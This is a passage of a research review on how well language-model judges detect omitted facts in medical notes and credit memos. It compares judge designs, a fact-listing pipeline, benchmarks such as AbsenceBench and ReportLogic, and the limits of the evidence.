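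The effect shows up in AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty note scores below a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. AUC works like paired discrimination, except that the two notes needn't be versions of each other. The best design had a paired discrimination of 0.634 on omissions but an AUC of only 0.575. At its own threshold, it flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of sound notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

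The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness caught more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about a third of the sound notes.

### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

A judge can catch more errors simply by becoming stricter about everything. Fox and colleagues saw this when they tested two prompts on MEDEC, the set of clinical texts with known errors. The prompts were identical except that one also asked whether the text was complete. The added question raised the share of faulty texts the judge caught from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of sound texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the researchers set both versions to flag 10% of sound texts, both versions caught the same share of faulty ones, so the new prompt was no better at telling good texts from bad. The nine-point gain would therefore mislead readers if it were reported without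 the rise in false alarms.

Most attempts to improve omission detection raised paired discrimination by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average. These were asking about completeness, using scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and asking eight times. None of them let a judge reliably distinguish single notes with omissions from sound ones at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less.

Telling a judge to report important omissions worked somewhat better. The judge, which Composo uses in its own product, originally had an instruction saying that "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that instruction didn't help, but replacing it with one to report important omissions raised detection to 25.6%, from 13.1% with the deletion alone. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. The judge still missed about three quarters of the notes with omissions.

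The researchers also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt and rewrites it using written feedback on its mistakes. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination in the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. Tuning a grader on a few dozen documents could produce similarly misleading gains.

### Why gaps are hard to find

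*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a much simpler version of the task. Each model saw a complete document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. An ordinary file-comparison program could do most of this instantly, but the best of the 14 models had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on the code.

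Finding added lines was far easier than finding missing ones. Three models scored at least 86 when the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code, but between 29 and 74 when lines were missing.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on relevant parts of its input, because a model can attend to an inserted line but not to a missing one. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but a placeholder also shows the model where to look, which would make the task easier whatever the cause. Someone checking a report can't add placeholders, because they don't know where the gaps are.

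None of these models is newer than mid-2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. The models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a more useful finding for long reports. A report that lacks one important fact could therefore be harder to check than one with many gaps.

Fox and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies with similar results. DeLucia and colleagues tested whether judges could tell if medical chatbot answers were complete, and found that they performed at or slightly above chance. Better prompts and rubrics mostly shifted the judges' threshold. Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing faulty answer keys caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones.

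### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues' most effective fix was to replace the open question "is anything missing?" with many narrow ones. A model lists the facts in the source, and a judge then looks for each one in the note. For the credit memo, the list would include the 8% customer loss, the interest cover of 3.1 and the minimum of 3.0.

A simple version of this listed about 62 facts per consultation and scored each note by the share it contained. Its paired discrimination on omissions was 0.817, well above that of every judge that gave only an overall verdict. But it flagged 98.7% of sound notes, because it flagged any note that was missing a fact, and no sensible note includes all of them.

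The multi-step version is more selective.

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest for severity, using the rubric described earlier.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is in the note, and a further check reviews those it marks absent.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

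The last step matters because one missing fact among 38 lowers a note's coverage by less than three percentage points, which barely shows in an average. In a test on 47 consultations, the researchers applied both methods to the same verdicts, at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

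The single-prompt version came from an early GEPA search. The winning prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one, but the judge couldn't do this during the search because it wasn't allowed to reason before answering. The prompt became useful when the researchers let the judge reason at length first. The judge then gave nearly every sound note exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. They ran the prompt three times and took the majority verdict.

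| | Multi-step version | Single-prompt version |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

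The single-prompt version catches more and costs about a tenth as much. But a reviewer who gets only a score of 9 has to search the whole note for the problem, whereas they can check a flag such as "clindamycin allergy missing" in seconds.

The multi-step version is poor at detecting invented content because it checks only whether expected facts are present. An invented survey removes none of those facts from the credit memo, so the memo's coverage stays the same. Anyone who uses this method also needs a separate check for unsupported claims. *CARE*, the system by Bedi and colleagues, separates the two tasks, using red flags for unsupported claims and blue flags for source sentences that the summary may have left out. The blue flags also give a reviewer specific text to examine.

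Having a list explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact, with a similar list, gave 0.786. Letting the ordinary judge reason at length raised its discrimination to 0.670 without the list and 0.699 with it, still below the result for separate verdicts.

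### A fact in the wrong place

Both versions fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere. In one of the researchers' examples, an important finding is gone from the examination section but still appears in the doctor's impression. The multi-step version flagged none of the 57 such notes. The single-prompt version flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

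It's debatable whether a judge should flag these notes, since anyone who reads to the end will find the fact. In 37 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the restatement was in the assessment or plan, which the next doctor would probably read. But someone who reads only the examination section would get the wrong impression. The same could happen with a bank memo that mentions the covenant minimum in an appendix but omits it from the risk section. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

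### How far the results carry over

The finding that ordinary judges can't detect omissions in single notes depends partly on the model. With the same prompt, which asked once for a score on support and completeness, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of sound ones, while the GPT-family judge flagged 4.7% and 5.7% respectively. When the researchers flagged every note that Gemini scored below 10, they caught 44.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. Both repaired versions caught fewer omissions in the main test but raised fewer false alarms.

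Gemini's reasoning could not be fully switched off, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the reasoning made the difference. Gemini still detected added or altered content better than omissions, with a paired discrimination of 0.961 for the former and 0.683 for the latter. Listing the facts still helped, but less. On the 47 consultations, the multi-step version with Gemini as its checker caught 22.1%, compared with 16.5% for Gemini's ordinary judgement, both at a false alarm rate of 2.1%.

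Thresholds set on the constructed notes did not work on real ones. Fox and colleagues ran three judges on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes. Of these notes, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error.

| Judge | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Multi-step version | 51.7% | 22.4% |
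| Single-prompt version | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Real notes usually lack more than one fact, which gives a judge more to find. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be omissions not recorded in the census. The single-prompt version caught 32.2% with a false-alarm rate of 5.2% after the researchers reset its threshold using these notes. A hospital would likewise have to set the threshold using its own notes.

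The evidence has other limits. All the consultations were in English, covered British or American primary and outpatient care, and used actors or scripts instead of real patients. The eight designs ran without reasoning, which many current systems use by default. The authors work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they designed the multi-step version they recommend. That version may have had an unfair advantage because it starts by listing facts from the transcript, as the authors did when they built the test. The simple 62-fact version somewhat reduces this concern, because it used different prompts and a different model to list the facts and did about as well on pairs. No clinician outside the author group has checked whether a doctor would object to the planted omissions.

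### When the missing part is an interpretation

The multi-step check would catch that the credit memo gives interest cover of 3.1 but omits the required minimum of 3.0. The writer could then pass the check by adding "the loan agreement sets a minimum of 3.0" to a paragraph about loan terms, still without pointing out that the company is close to a breach.

A list of source facts can't include that conclusion because the file never states it. Fox and colleagues required every item on their lists to have a supporting quotation from the transcript. This works fairly well for consultations, since a doctor often says the working diagnosis aloud, but a credit analyst has to work out the conclusion from the figures.

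A credit expert could add the conclusion to the list by hand, and similar expert guidance helped the judges in the study by Han and colleagues. But the expert has to do the analysis before the grader can check it, and a grader using the list can't reward a good conclusion the expert didn't think of.

Even factual completeness can require more than a flat list. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a set of 1,813 everyday research questions, each with an image and an evidence-backed rubric verified by human experts. Of these questions, 98% need something beyond isolated facts that a flat checklist can't represent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. GAMUT measures how complete models' answers are, not whether judges notice gaps on their own. The models' rankings stayed much the same under different judges, but those judges could still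 have overlooked the same omissions.

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of how well judges grade reasoning. Three trained annotators compared pairs of machine-written research reports on eight aspects of their logic, including whether the evidence was sufficient, whether the report explained how the evidence led to the conclusion, and whether it stated its uncertainties.

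Annotators agreed much more when they had specific questions to answer. Without a rubric, pairs of annotators agreed on the better report 70.1% of the time, and multi-rater kappa was 0.37. With questions written for the two reports being compared, agreement rose to 81.7% and kappa to 0.71. This suggests that graders can judge interpretation fairly consistently if someone first works out what to look for in each report.

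Automated judges matched the annotators less often. Zhao and colleagues counted a judge as right only if it chose the same report as the annotators whichever report came first. On questions from existing tests of research systems, GPT-5 was right 62.75% of the time, Qwen3-Max 73.53%, and a judge the researchers had trained for the task 74.50%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 102 pairs, which would mean the trained judge got one more pair right than Qwen3-Max.

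The researchers also planted defects in 300 cases. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was unusually likely to prefer a report with a broken link between its evidence and its conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that such models fill in the missing step themselves and then don't notice that the report lacks it. If so, a strong reasoner could be a poor judge of the credit memo, because it would draw the obvious conclusion from 3.1 and 3.0 and treat the memo as if it had stated it. Judges also tended to prefer longer reports when the logic was the same, so padding a memo might help its writer more than explaining the reasoning would.

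*ReportLogic* mostly tests whether a report justifies its conclusions. A memo that draws no conclusion might lose marks for lacking a clear position, but the test doesn't isolate that fault. To isolate it, researchers could take memos that explain the covenant risk and delete only the explanation, leaving both figures in place. They would then need to record how often a judge prefers the original when given both versions, and how often it flags the shortened memo when given only that one.
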